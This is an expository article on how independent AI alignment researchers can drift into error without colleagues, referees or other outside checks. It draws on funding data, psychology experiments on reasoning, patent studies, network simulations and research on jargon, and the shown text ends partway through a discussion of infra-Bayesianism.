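# How Solo AI Alignment Researchers Go Wrong Without Outside Checks

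## Solo alignment research and the checks it lacks

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems act reliably as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, uses similar wording. Most alignment researchers work in companies, universities, non-profit groups or government institutes. A minority work alone, some of them for years, on grants or their own savings. Some of these solo researchers do well, but others slowly lose touch with anything that could show them to be wrong, and end up with work that nobody else can use or refute.

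### Experiments, proofs and concepts

Alignment research can be experimental, mathematical or conceptual, and many projects mix these. Experimental researchers train or probe a model and measure what happens. For example, to test whether a model overlooks flaws in code it wrote itself, a researcher can plant flaws in the code, ask for a review and count how many the model reports. Mathematical researchers prove theorems about idealised systems, such as theorems about when an agent has no incentive to stop its operators switching it off. Conceptual researchers try to clarify what the problem is, for instance by asking what it would mean for a model to be honest or which kinds of failure a training method leaves open.

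Sources draw these boundaries differently. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 head count, puts conceptual work under technical research, alongside machine learning. Its example is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned even when its trainers could not spot a false answer. MATS (2026), a fellowship that places about 120 new researchers with about 100 mentors per cohort, offers separate Empirical and Theory tracks.

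For someone working alone, the strands differ in how mistakes come to light. A solo researcher can see their own experiment fail. A competent stranger can check each step of a proof, as can a proof checker, a program that verifies each inference, but the proof alone doesn't show whether its assumptions fit any real AI system. Mistakes in conceptual arguments are the hardest to catch alone. Usually another person who knows the subject has to think of a case in which the argument fails, and a solo researcher may not know such a person. Conceptual work is also easy to do at home because it needs little equipment.

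### Who counts as independent, and who pays

An independent researcher sets their own research agenda outside any employer or university. The word has a looser sense in news about funding. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), it means outside the large AI companies. The article covers a donation to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI spoke of "independent teams", and projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The fund's first round went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Very little of this describes a researcher working alone.

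Some self-employed researchers have an experienced mentor who suggests problems and reads their drafts. It is mainly those without a mentor who can go wrong without anyone noticing.

For most of the past decade, the best-known source of money for solo alignment researchers was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals when few others did. Its fictionalised list of borderline applications includes a typical request for a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. EA Funds, which houses the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average is roughly $43,000 a grant, though the total covers organisations and projects of every kind.

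The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that many other funders have arrived and that the fund's managers have other things to do with their time. It also mentions legal friction, caused in part by grants to individuals. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still takes applications from individuals and expects most of its grants to stay below $150,000. EA Funds says openly that most of these grants will achieve little or nothing and that an occasional great success has to make up for the rest. Under this approach, known as hits-based funding, a funder can be content with a portfolio in which many solo projects fail, and a failed grant need not prompt any inquiry into what went wrong.

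### The checks an institution supplies

An outside check is anything beyond the researcher's control that can show an idea is wrong, such as a colleague, a referee, an experiment or a proof checker. Laboratories and universities provide several of these checks whether or not the researcher wants them.

Marius Hobbhahn (2022) points out in *Some advice on independent research* that a supervisor may urge a researcher to abandon a failing project, whereas someone working alone has to make that decision unprompted. He thinks people usually make it too late. He was a doctoral student at the time and had done independent research on the side for about a year, so he had experienced both arrangements at once.

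Colleagues provide a less formal check. They hear an idea while it is still half-formed, so its author may lose only an afternoon to an objection that could have undone a year of work if it had come later. Solo researchers can have these conversations at conferences or by writing to strangers, but they have to arrange them.

Independent researchers can submit papers to conferences for review, but many publish instead on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the field's discussion. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS found that a LessWrong post was the most common kind of publication. Readers there can be perceptive, but nobody assigns them posts to read. Experienced researchers skip most posts that don't look promising to them, partly because explaining what is wrong with an argument takes work. An author who gets no response cannot tell whether readers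 agreed, saw a fatal flaw or never opened the post.

Other people can still check a solo researcher's experiments by replicating them, provided that the researcher publishes the code and someone cares enough to run it, but a purely conceptual argument has nothing to rerun.

A deadline forces a researcher to put an idea into a form that other people can judge. Problems with the idea often appear at that point, though the deadline itself cannot show that the idea is false. Grants end on a fixed date, so a solo researcher on a stipend still has a weak version of this check, while someone living on savings may have none. Hobbhahn advises people to set their own deadline by committing from the start to publish an answer to their research question, even if the answer is that nothing worked.

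A solo researcher can still have many checks, including experiments, proof checkers, referees, critics on a forum, and a funder who decides whether to renew. But they lose the people who would step in unasked. Except for the funding ending, the remaining checks happen only if the researcher seeks them out, and that decision depends on the same judgement that needs checking.

Some programmes advertise the mentors and peers that solo researchers lack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows from outside OpenAI get a stipend, a mentor and a group of peers, and each must produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output by the end. MATS is a similar programme. Of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme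 or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. One told MATS that independent research is "incredibly grueling and lonesome". These ratings show what participants missed when they worked alone, but they don't show that participants with mentors made fewer mistakes.

Some people who want supervision work alone because no organisation has room for them. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can mentor and supervise junior ones.

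### Ordinary error and drift

Mistakes are an ordinary part of research, even in laboratories. Steven Byrnes, who started alignment work as a hobby in 2019 before becoming a full-time independent researcher, has said that the first original ideas he blogged about turned out to be bad. He moved on to others. When he later applied for a grant, the fund turned him down but usefully told him exactly what was missing.

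Drift is a gradual loss of contact with outside checks, in which errors accumulate unnoticed. For example, a researcher working alone might adopt a slightly faulty definition of "goal" in January. A colleague would probably have questioned it by February. Without one, she uses the definition to classify AI systems in the spring and to argue in the autumn about which ones are safe, then bases a research plan on both the following year. None of these steps has to be foolish, but by the time a reader objects to the definition, accepting the objection would mean giving up two years of work, and the reader has to learn all of that work before being able to say what is wrong with it.

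Living and working alone is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a researcher to drift into error. A group can drift together if all its members share one assumption. An independent researcher may not drift at all if they run experiments every week or have a hostile correspondent who is good at spotting mistakes.

### Hobbhahn's paradox

Hobbhahn begins with what he calls a perceived paradox, that hardly anyone, it seems, should be doing independent research. To do it well, a person must be able to set an agenda, carry out the research, stay disciplined, and evaluate and correct their own results. People who can do all this can often get better offers from institutions. People who can't yet do it are unlikely to produce good work alone unless they have a mentor or unusual talent.

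He does not think the paradox holds up, for good reasons. Someone may have an agenda that no existing group pursues. Doctoral students may do safety research on the side because their main project is unrelated. Some people want part-time work or a particular place to live, and there may be too few jobs. Byrnes confirmed the point about location in a comment on Hobbhahn's post. He did not want to move to another city, and few organisations that might have hired him took remote workers at the time. None of these reasons is about ability, so it would be a mistake to infer from the paradox that solo researchers are people no organisation wanted to hire.

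His description of what usually happens is gloomier. On the "default path", a person excited about alignment has an idea and writes a proposal, which looks plausible to somebody with general knowledge of the field and gets a grant. The researcher makes some early progress, then hits roadblocks that prove more serious than they first appeared. He or she narrows the project to get around them, finds the smaller version still too ambitious, and picks one subquestion to work on. When the grant runs low, the researcher publishes the unfinished work as a post, gets encouraging comments from a few readers, and moves on to something else, privately dissatisfied.

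This is Hobbhahn's impression from his own experience and many conversations with people considering the same route, and he doesn't count how many people follow it. His account describes wasted effort more than drift, because the researcher knows by the end that the project went badly. But several conditions for drift are present. Nobody with detailed knowledge questioned the plan at the start or told the researcher to stop midway, and the feedback at the end rewarded effort. A less dissatisfied researcher with another grant or larger savings could continue this way for years.

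### Wentworth's happier account

John Wentworth had published a much more cheerful description of solo research in 2021. He was 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and worked on alignment and the theory of agency, the study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and received his first grant about a year later. He spent about a day on a grant application and heard back in about a month. He posted most of his results directly to LessWrong and was glad to be free of academic bureaucracy.

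He also argued that alignment had no settled concepts and methods, and that finding the right ones was a central part of the job. Someone who isn't committed to an existing agenda is free to look for them, while an employee on a senior colleague's project may not be. He acknowledged that without shared concepts, an independent researcher must spend a great deal of time explaining what they are doing and why, with plenty of examples, both to get paid and to get useful responses. The freedom he valued therefore also makes a new idea hard for anyone else to check.

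The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Wentworth addressed people who already had roughly graduate-level technical skills and wanted to chart their own course. Hobbhahn had a broader group in mind, including beginners, who he thought would often do better to study or replicate existing work first. He names Wentworth as a very good example of someone with reason to be independent, and mentions that Wentworth had supervised many MATS scholars, so he was hardly cut off. Wentworth's account is also a success story, written to encourage others by someone whose grants came through. The income, freedom and quick decisions he describes are evidence that the life suited him, but a researcher can be happy or miserable whether or not the research is right.

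### How many people this concerns

Nobody appears to have published a count of independent alignment researchers for 2025 or 2026. The closest figure is from 2022, when *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300. About 80 of them were in a category called "Other", which also included academics and people in programmes such as MATS, so only some of those 80 must have been independent. They were identified by going through everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months. This method missed anyone who had stopped posting, and researchers who show their work to nobody are the most at risk of drift.

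By 2025 the technical field had grown to about 600 full-time researchers, according to a similar estimate that counted people by organisation and included only a handful of one-person entries. If the mixed category had doubled along with the field, it would now hold about 160 people, but that is a guess.

In a 2024 survey of alumni from the MATS programme's early cohorts, about 21 of the 72 respondents (29%) described themselves as doing alignment research independently. Fewer than half of the alumni replied. All 21 had had a mentor and a cohort, and many had kept those contacts, so they are probably among the better connected of those who work alone. In a later survey of 123 alumni, MATS found that most respondents were at safety organisations, but warned that engaged and successful people tend to be more likely to reply.

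Grant funding for this sort of work expanded quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020 and 263 from 878 between March 2022 and March 2023, raising its acceptance rate from about 16% to 30%. The grants covered all kinds of projects, so these figures can't be used to work out how many solo researchers were funded.

No study measures how often such researchers drift. The closest evidence on outcomes is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), a review of 23 of the fund's grants at least two years after it made them. Sempere judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and that six had fallen short, three of them outright failures. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The grants funded projects as different as YouTube videos about alignment and a community centre in Moscow,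 and Sempere relied on quick public searches. He followed up on some of the grants, and it seemed to him that a few of the grantees he had found little about had produced something, though it was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess.

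## How working alone affects error

Nobody appears to have compared alignment researchers who work alone for years with similar people who work in groups. The nearest evidence comes from psychological research on how people check their own reasoning and from a large study of patents. Most of this evidence counts against working alone, though computer simulations of research communities suggest that researchers can also be too closely connected.

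### Testing your own guess

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of something more specific, such as numbers going up in twos, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. These fit the guess, but they also fit the real rule, so the answer was yes every time. A student could go on like this forever without discovering the mistake. Trying a set that breaks the guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal it. If the answer is still yes, the guess is wrong. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help, because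 both rules exclude it.

Only six students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. On average, the six had tried eight sets and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 never tried a set that conflicted with any of the reasons they had written down. Students with a science background did no better than arts students.

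Hearing that they were wrong helped many of the students, and ten of the 22 got the rule right at their next announcement. But some only reworded their rule and apparently took it for a new one. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After Wason told her this was wrong, she tried three more sets of numbers, all of which fitted the rejected rule. She then announced that the third number equals the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule.

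The task is artificial. Wason acknowledged that students used to number puzzles might have expected only one possible answer, and that the real rule might have seemed too trivial to consider. Testing cases that you expect to work can also be sensible. If the real rule had been even numbers going up in twos, a student who guessed "numbers going up in twos" and tried 7, 9, 11 would have learned of the mistake at once. This approach fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, and the student can't know in advance whether it is.

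The ten students who recovered had someone in the room who knew the answer and told them they were wrong. Wason pointed out that in real life "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", so people can only check them against evidence. A solo researcher with a purely conceptual argument has little evidence of that kind. If she defines deception in AI systems and then collects examples that her definition handles well, she is doing much the same as the student who wrote down 8, 10, 12, but she has nobody to tell her if her conclusion is wrong.

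### Judging your own arguments

People also tend to go easier on their own arguments than on other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), an online experiment with 237 people in the United States. Participants solved five short logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had originally given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as another person's.

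About half of the participants (53%) later said they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They were somewhat able to tell good arguments from bad ones, rejecting 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether writing out an argument is enough to expose a mistake. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. On the problem that the researchers would later manipulate, only 23 of 164 participants changed their answer, and they abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. The researchers then presented participants' own arguments on that problem as someone else's. Participants who didn't notice rejected 58% of these arguments, and again they rejected more of the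 arguments for wrong answers (69%) than for right ones (43%).

The people who noticed the swap tended to do well on the problems. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, therefore suggests that some of the others may not have been paying much attention. They were earning 70 cents for about ten minutes' work. Alignment researchers care much more about their arguments and would recognise them at once, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for researchers. The second experiment is more worrying for those who work solo, because writing out the reasons for an idea is most of what they can do to check it alone.

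The trick also changed two things at once, since participants thought both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues believe the disagreement matters, citing earlier research in which people were lenient towards anyone's argument if they agreed with the conclusion. A friend who already shares a researcher's views may therefore be a weak check.

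The researchers suggest that this laziness does little harm in conversation. A speaker can save effort by starting with a rough argument, because the listener will object to the weak parts and the speaker can then improve them. Someone who works alone also starts with a rough argument, but nobody objects to it.

David Moshman and Molly Geil's 1998 study, *Collaborative Reasoning*, compared groups with individuals on the selection task, another of Wason's puzzles. Trouche and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can recognise a good argument. Four cards show, for instance, E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose E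 and 4. Only 9% of the students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, only about 40% of groups that size will include someone who can. The groups' actual success rate was far enough above 40% to suggest that discussion itself helped, although the 9% comes from just 32 students. However, people accept the answer to this puzzle once somebody explains it. Arguments about how future AI systems will behave rarely end so clearly, and a group that discusses them might just adopt the view of its most confident member.

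### Intuition without feedback

After years on a problem, researchers often have strong feelings about which ideas will work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when to trust such feelings. Kahneman had studied how experts' judgement fails, and Klein had studied experts who judge well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on most points, including that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. An experienced nurse notices that a baby is ill in much the same way as anyone notices that a friend looks tired.

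Intuition of this kind requires an environment with reliable signs of what is going on, and enough opportunity to learn those signs through practice and good feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasters don't meet both, and in a study by Philip Tetlock that Kahneman and Klein discuss, highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

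Experiments and proofs give fairly quick feedback, so those parts of alignment research can meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that includes mathematicians among the professions with real expertise. But other questions are more like long-term forecasting, such as whether a theorem applies to AI systems that nobody has built yet, or whether a safety plan will still work on a system far more capable than today's. The answers may take years, and if a plan is never used, researchers may never learn whether it would have worked.

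A person can be an expert at one of these tasks and a beginner at another. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal among professionals. Their example is auditors, who may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher with an excellent record of proofs could easily be overconfident when judging whether her proofs apply to real systems.

A researcher working alone can't rely on how confident she feels to tell whether she is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when that information is weak or redundant. After three years of building a theory alone, she has had plenty of time to make its parts fit together, so she may feel confident in it even if the evidence is poor.

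Experienced colleagues have also had little feedback about AI systems that don't exist yet, so their feeling that an idea is hopeless may be less reliable than their seniority suggests. They can still help by giving a specific objection, which the researcher can examine for herself.

### How unnoticed errors add up

Suppose a researcher working alone writes an argument with 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and has a 5% chance of making an unnoticed mistake at each step. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A reviewer might raise that chance by catching some of the mistakes.

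If a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes and the author fixes them, the risk at each step drops to 2%, and the chance that the whole argument holds rises to 67%. But the reviewer might share some of the author's assumptions. If those assumptions keep her from noticing half of the mistakes and she catches 60% of the rest, the risk at each step drops only to 3.5%, and the chance that the argument holds rises only to 49%.

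| Who checks the argument | Risk of a remaining mistake at each step | Chance that all 20 steps hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody except the author | 5% | 36% |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 2% | 67% |
| One reviewer who is blind to half of the mistakes | 3.5% | 49% |
| Two reviewers who each catch 60% independently | 0.8% | 85% |
| Two reviewers who are blind to the same half | 2.9% | 56% |

Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot soon stops helping. Even if they caught every mistake they were able to see, their chance of catching a given mistake would be only 60%. A second reviewer with different assumptions helps more than many reviewers who share the same ones.

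The timing of review also matters. If the author finishes all 20 steps before the reviewer sees them, on average about seven steps come after the first mistake, and she may have to redo them. If a perfect reviewer checked the work after every five steps, that number would drop to about two.

Multiplying the chances that each step is right oversimplifies real arguments. A conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is wrong, and some steps have independent support. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a bad definition near the start can spoil several later steps. Clustering makes a flawless argument more likely than multiplication suggests, but it also means that one unnoticed mistake can do more damage.

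### Lone inventors and teams

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, 2010) examined whether inventors who work alone produce more extreme results in both directions. It analysed more than half a million patented inventions, measuring success by citations from later patents. The pattern would be reasonable to expect, because people who work alone have nobody to stop their bad ideas or water down their strange and brilliant ones. A funder who practises hits-based funding might gladly accept more failures in exchange for more breakthroughs.

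Singh and Fleming found that lone inventors had more very poor results and fewer breakthroughs than teams, especially if they had no organisation behind them. They traced part of the difference to team members' varied technical experience, which mainly helped teams avoid poor inventions, and part to contacts outside the team, which mainly helped produce breakthroughs.

The comparison with alignment is loose. Citations measure influence as well as quality, and a team has more people to publicize its work. Inventors who work alone may also lack money or equipment, which would hurt their results even if they had plenty of critics. Every invention in the data had passed a patent examiner's review, while an alignment theory can be posted online without any review. The size of the gap between lone inventors and teams is therefore very weak evidence about alignment. The direction of the gap is more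 likely to hold there, because a colleague can stop a bad idea early in almost any field.

Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, found that lone inventors benefited more from past collaboration than teams did. Lone inventors with that experience could even outperform teams at inventions that are hard to split into separate parts, though the researchers agree that earlier studies consistently found teams ahead.

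Conceptual alignment research is often hard to divide among people, because changing one definition can affect everything else. If the finding applies to this kind of research, it is encouraging for people who go solo after some years of working with others, but much less so for those who have worked alone from the start.

### Can researchers be too well connected?

If everyone in a field hears everything at once, a few discouraging results may persuade them all to abandon an approach that deserved more time. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this problem with a computer model that two economists had first suggested. The agents in the model are simple programs, but it helps to imagine them as doctors. They have an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which is slightly better although they don't know that yet. Each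 round of the simulation then goes like this:

1. Each doctor picks the treatment that currently looks better to her and gives it to a group of patients. If she picks the old one, she learns nothing about the new one.
2. She shares her results with the doctors she has links to.
3. She updates her opinion of the new treatment, using her own results and those she has heard about.
4. The next round begins.

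Eventually the doctors either all settle on the new treatment or all give it up. If they give it up, nobody produces more evidence about it, so they never discover their mistake.

Suppose several doctors have bad luck with the new treatment early on. If every doctor hears every result, they may all go back to the old treatment. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, so doctors further away keep using the new treatment, and their better results can later win the others back. Zollman found that, in some contexts, a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. But a community with fewer links takes longer to reach an answer.

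*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied the model's settings and found that the benefit of having fewer links often disappears. Cutting links protects the doctors from being misled by bad luck, so it is only worth doing when that is likely, which means that evidence is scarce and the options are nearly equal. For example, if the new treatment works 55% of the time and a doctor gives it to ten patients, there is a 26% chance that fewer than half of them recover. With 1,000 patients, the chance is below 0.1%. It is also below 1% with only ten patients if the treatment works 80% of the time.

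Evidence is scarce in much alignment research, so the model's narrow conditions might hold there more often than in medicine. But the model also assumes that every trial of the new treatment produces some evidence, and that enough trials would reveal which treatment is better. Work on a conceptual argument may produce no evidence, however long it continues.

Rosenstock and colleagues argued in the abstract of their 2016 preprint that only robust results should guide real communities, and described reducing connections as "a robustly poor recommendation". They dropped that sentence from the published abstract but kept the finding that the benefit of fewer connections depends on the model's settings. Simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) suggest that distrust also slows learning, since agents who discounted evidence from their neighbours took longer to reach the truth.

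All the doctors in Zollman's model share their results with somebody. A solo researcher who publishes regularly and reads some of what others publish is like a doctor with only a few neighbours, and the model gives some support to working that way. A researcher who shows her work to nobody has no neighbours. Nobody else will learn of her idea if it is right, and if early bad luck makes her give up a good idea, nobody else's results will bring her back to it.

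### What mentors pass on

Mentors can pass on their own mistakes, which is another reason to keep some distance from them. Several commenters raised this on *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), a LessWrong post by John Wentworth. Wentworth had spent the summer training about a dozen people through MATS and wanted newcomers to get better at finding the problems in their own plans.

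The statistician Radford Neal imagined a newcomer who suggests one idea after another while a more experienced person explains why each won't work. Eventually the newcomer thinks of something original. This seems like progress, but one of the explanations might have been wrong, and the field might need somebody who can see why. Neal thought newcomers would find it easier to question an explanation they had read in a paper than one they had heard from a mentor.

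Wentworth replied that he gives the people he mentors very little feedback on their ideas, because he doesn't want them to defer to his judgement. He thinks they should look for problems together with peers, whom they won't hesitate to contradict. Another commenter, GeneSmith, similarly worried that the most talented students would compete to get into training programmes, where hearing a plausible explanation of some difficulty might make it harder for them to notice if the explanation was wrong.

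Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, worried more about the concepts people pick up. Wentworth's trainees had spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about a plan, and a third day doing the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most influential writers on alignment. Kulveit's impression was that too many people had trained themselves to imagine Yudkowsky's reactions. He thought this had harmed alignment research on average, because it pushed people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts.

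Wentworth said he designed the exercise to keep his views separate from the trainees' own. As evidence, he mentioned conversations in which he disagreed with a trainee, who replied that the imaginary Wentworth had said the same thing. This suggests the trainee could predict his opinion without sharing it, but Wentworth more or less admitted that it doesn't show the trainee had kept a separate set of concepts.

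Neither side in this discussion had any measurements. But if Neal and Kulveit are right, a popular mentor could train a generation of reviewers to miss the same mistakes, and adding more of those reviewers would help little, as in the last row of the table above. Their worry is a much better reason to have several critics with different backgrounds than to have none, and Neal himself said that newcomers should learn something about past work.

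Wentworth also argued in the same thread that the world already provides a great deal of evidence about whether an idea will work, even without a formal experiment. Another researcher, Quintin Pope, replied that reasoning correctly without such experiments is very difficult. He thought the alignment community dismisses potentially useful ideas too quickly, and often for the wrong reasons. Wentworth answered that in such an unsettled field nobody will prove beyond doubt that an idea works or fails, so most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work. He added that one or two people might pursue such an idea anyway, so that the field doesn't make all the same bets.

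That leaves a role for a few solo researchers with unpopular ideas, if those ideas really are different. Wentworth doubts that newcomers' ideas usually are. Much later, a commenter who was a fairly senior researcher in another discipline agreed that specialists tend to think alike, and suggested pairing outsiders with experts or adding them to expert teams. The commenter admitted that this suggestion might be self-serving, because they wanted to work with alignment researchers but hadn't found a way in.

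## Private frameworks and vocabulary

A researcher who works on an unsettled problem for years usually needs some new terms. If she coins them faster than other people learn them, she can end up with a private framework, a system of concepts and terms that only she can use or judge. Each step can seem sensible at the time.

### How a hunch becomes a premise

A hypothetical researcher trains small language models at home. She notices twice that a model is slow to learn a second task after long training on a first. She calls this "goal inertia", which saves her a sentence each time she writes about it.

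A few months later, she uses the name as a premise, writing that powerful models will resist correction because of goal inertia. In physics, a heavier object is harder to push, so the word "inertia" can lead readers to think that a more powerful model must be harder to correct. But she hasn't shown that her models have goals, or that the effect grows as models become more powerful.

To compare models, she next defines "inertial depth" as the amount of goal inertia a model has. The "freezing point" is the inertial depth beyond which retraining fails, and a "frozen" model is one that has passed it. By the second year, her posts contain claims such as "oversight cannot make a frozen model safe". A reader who doubts this claim has to work back through the definitions to discover that it is based on two small models.

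Most readers will give up on a post that uses many unfamiliar terms. Suppose a fifth of the remaining readers quit at each new term. After ten terms, about 11% (0.8^10) are left, so if 200 people open the post, about 21 finish it. Suppose also that five of the 200 know enough to spot a particular mistake. If they quit at the same rate as everyone else, there is a 57% chance that none of them reaches the end. With only five terms, a third of the readers finish, and the chance of losing all five experts drops to 14%.

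The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and real readers don't leave at a steady rate. Those who get past the first few terms may well stay, but they are mostly people who accepted the first definition. They can find mistakes in the later steps but are unlikely to question goal inertia itself. The researcher hears fewer objections and may take the silence for agreement. When newcomers do object, they use ordinary words that don't quite match her definitions, so she can sincerely reply that they have misunderstood.

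A private word also makes earlier work harder to find. Machine-learning researchers study networks that become hard to retrain, but they call the problem "loss of plasticity", so a search for "goal inertia" won't turn up their papers. Well-connected researchers can have the same trouble. Those in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, have sometimes given new names to earlier work.

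### Jargon and citations

Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, tested whether papers with more jargon are cited less. They chose 21,486 papers about caves, a subject studied by geologists, zoologists and anthropologists, who have separate vocabularies. According to Kornei (2021), in the New York Times article *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?*, Martínez collected about 1,500 jargon terms from review studies and the glossaries of caving books, and Mammola wrote a program to calculate how much of each title and abstract was jargon.

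Papers with a larger share of jargon had fewer citations. None of the papers with more than 450 citations had any jargon in the title, and in almost all of their abstracts, jargon made up less than 1% of the words.

The word "reduces" in the study's title overstates the evidence, which shows only that jargon and low citation counts go together. In *Jargon for Trouble*, Noichl found a similar pattern in 64,813 philosophy papers, using rare words as a stand-in for jargon. He described the work as a weekend project and asked readers to check it. He suggested two explanations but couldn't choose between them. Difficult titles may put readers off, or papers on narrow topics may need rare words and also interest fewer people. If the second explanation is right, using plainer words wouldn't increase citations much.

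The pattern also differs between fields. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) examined 12 million abstracts. In mathematics, abstracts with more specialised vocabulary tended to get more citations, while in biology, those with more words peculiar to the field tended to get fewer. But in all 19 broad fields studied, abstracts with more words peculiar to their field tended to be cited by a narrower range of disciplines. This is what one would expect if insiders keep reading and outsiders stop, and everyone except the author is an outsider to a private framework.

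Citations are a poor measure of clarity. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared common advice about abstracts with citation counts and found that following half of the advice, including advice to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations.

These studies mostly concern words that many people in a field already share. Acronyms are closer to private terms, since authors often invent them for a single paper. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports a study that found more than 1.1 million different acronyms in scientific papers. Only about 2,000 were in regular use, and 79% appeared fewer than ten times. A reader who learns a newly coined acronym will probably never need it again.

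A glossary may not bring readers back. Ohio State University researchers found that jargon put people off even when the text defined it immediately, according to Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020). Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, thinks difficult words make people feel that a message isn't meant for them. Alignment researchers are probably more patient with jargon, but they also have plenty of other things to read.

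Some funders may reward unusual vocabulary. Kornei mentions an analysis of almost 20,000 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, in which proposals whose abstracts used fewer common words tended to win more money. This too is only a correlation, but a solo researcher who lives on grants might get more funding for writing that loses her readers.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe. Few people could follow the first version. It is a useful case because its creators and others later restated much of it in standard terms, so readers can compare the two versions.

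Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing the theory of infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, signed "Diffractor and Vanessa". Kosoy had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years before turning to alignment, and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. She supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, Appel wrote them up and filled in the proofs, and three other people helped with drafts. Kosoy was therefore not working alone, but the first version was still very demanding to read.

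A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each one a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. Many guarantees that it will learn well assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly right. But the world contains the agent and much else, so any complete description of the world would be too complicated for the agent to use.

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, an agent might see a stream of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern it can work out. It can't learn to predict the whole stream, but it can learn that every second digit is 0. In infra-Bayesianism, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second digit is 0.

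The agent works out how each action would do under the least favourable distribution in the set, then takes the action whose worst case is best. Suppose it knows that one slot machine pays out between 40% and 90% of the time and another between 50% and 60%. It picks the second machine, which pays out at least half the time, even though the first might pay out much more often.

Sets like these, called credal sets in the theory of imprecise probability, are much older than infra-Bayesianism. They are usually convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991) wrote two of the standard works on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have their own probabilities. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged in the first sentence of their summary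 that they drew on this theory.

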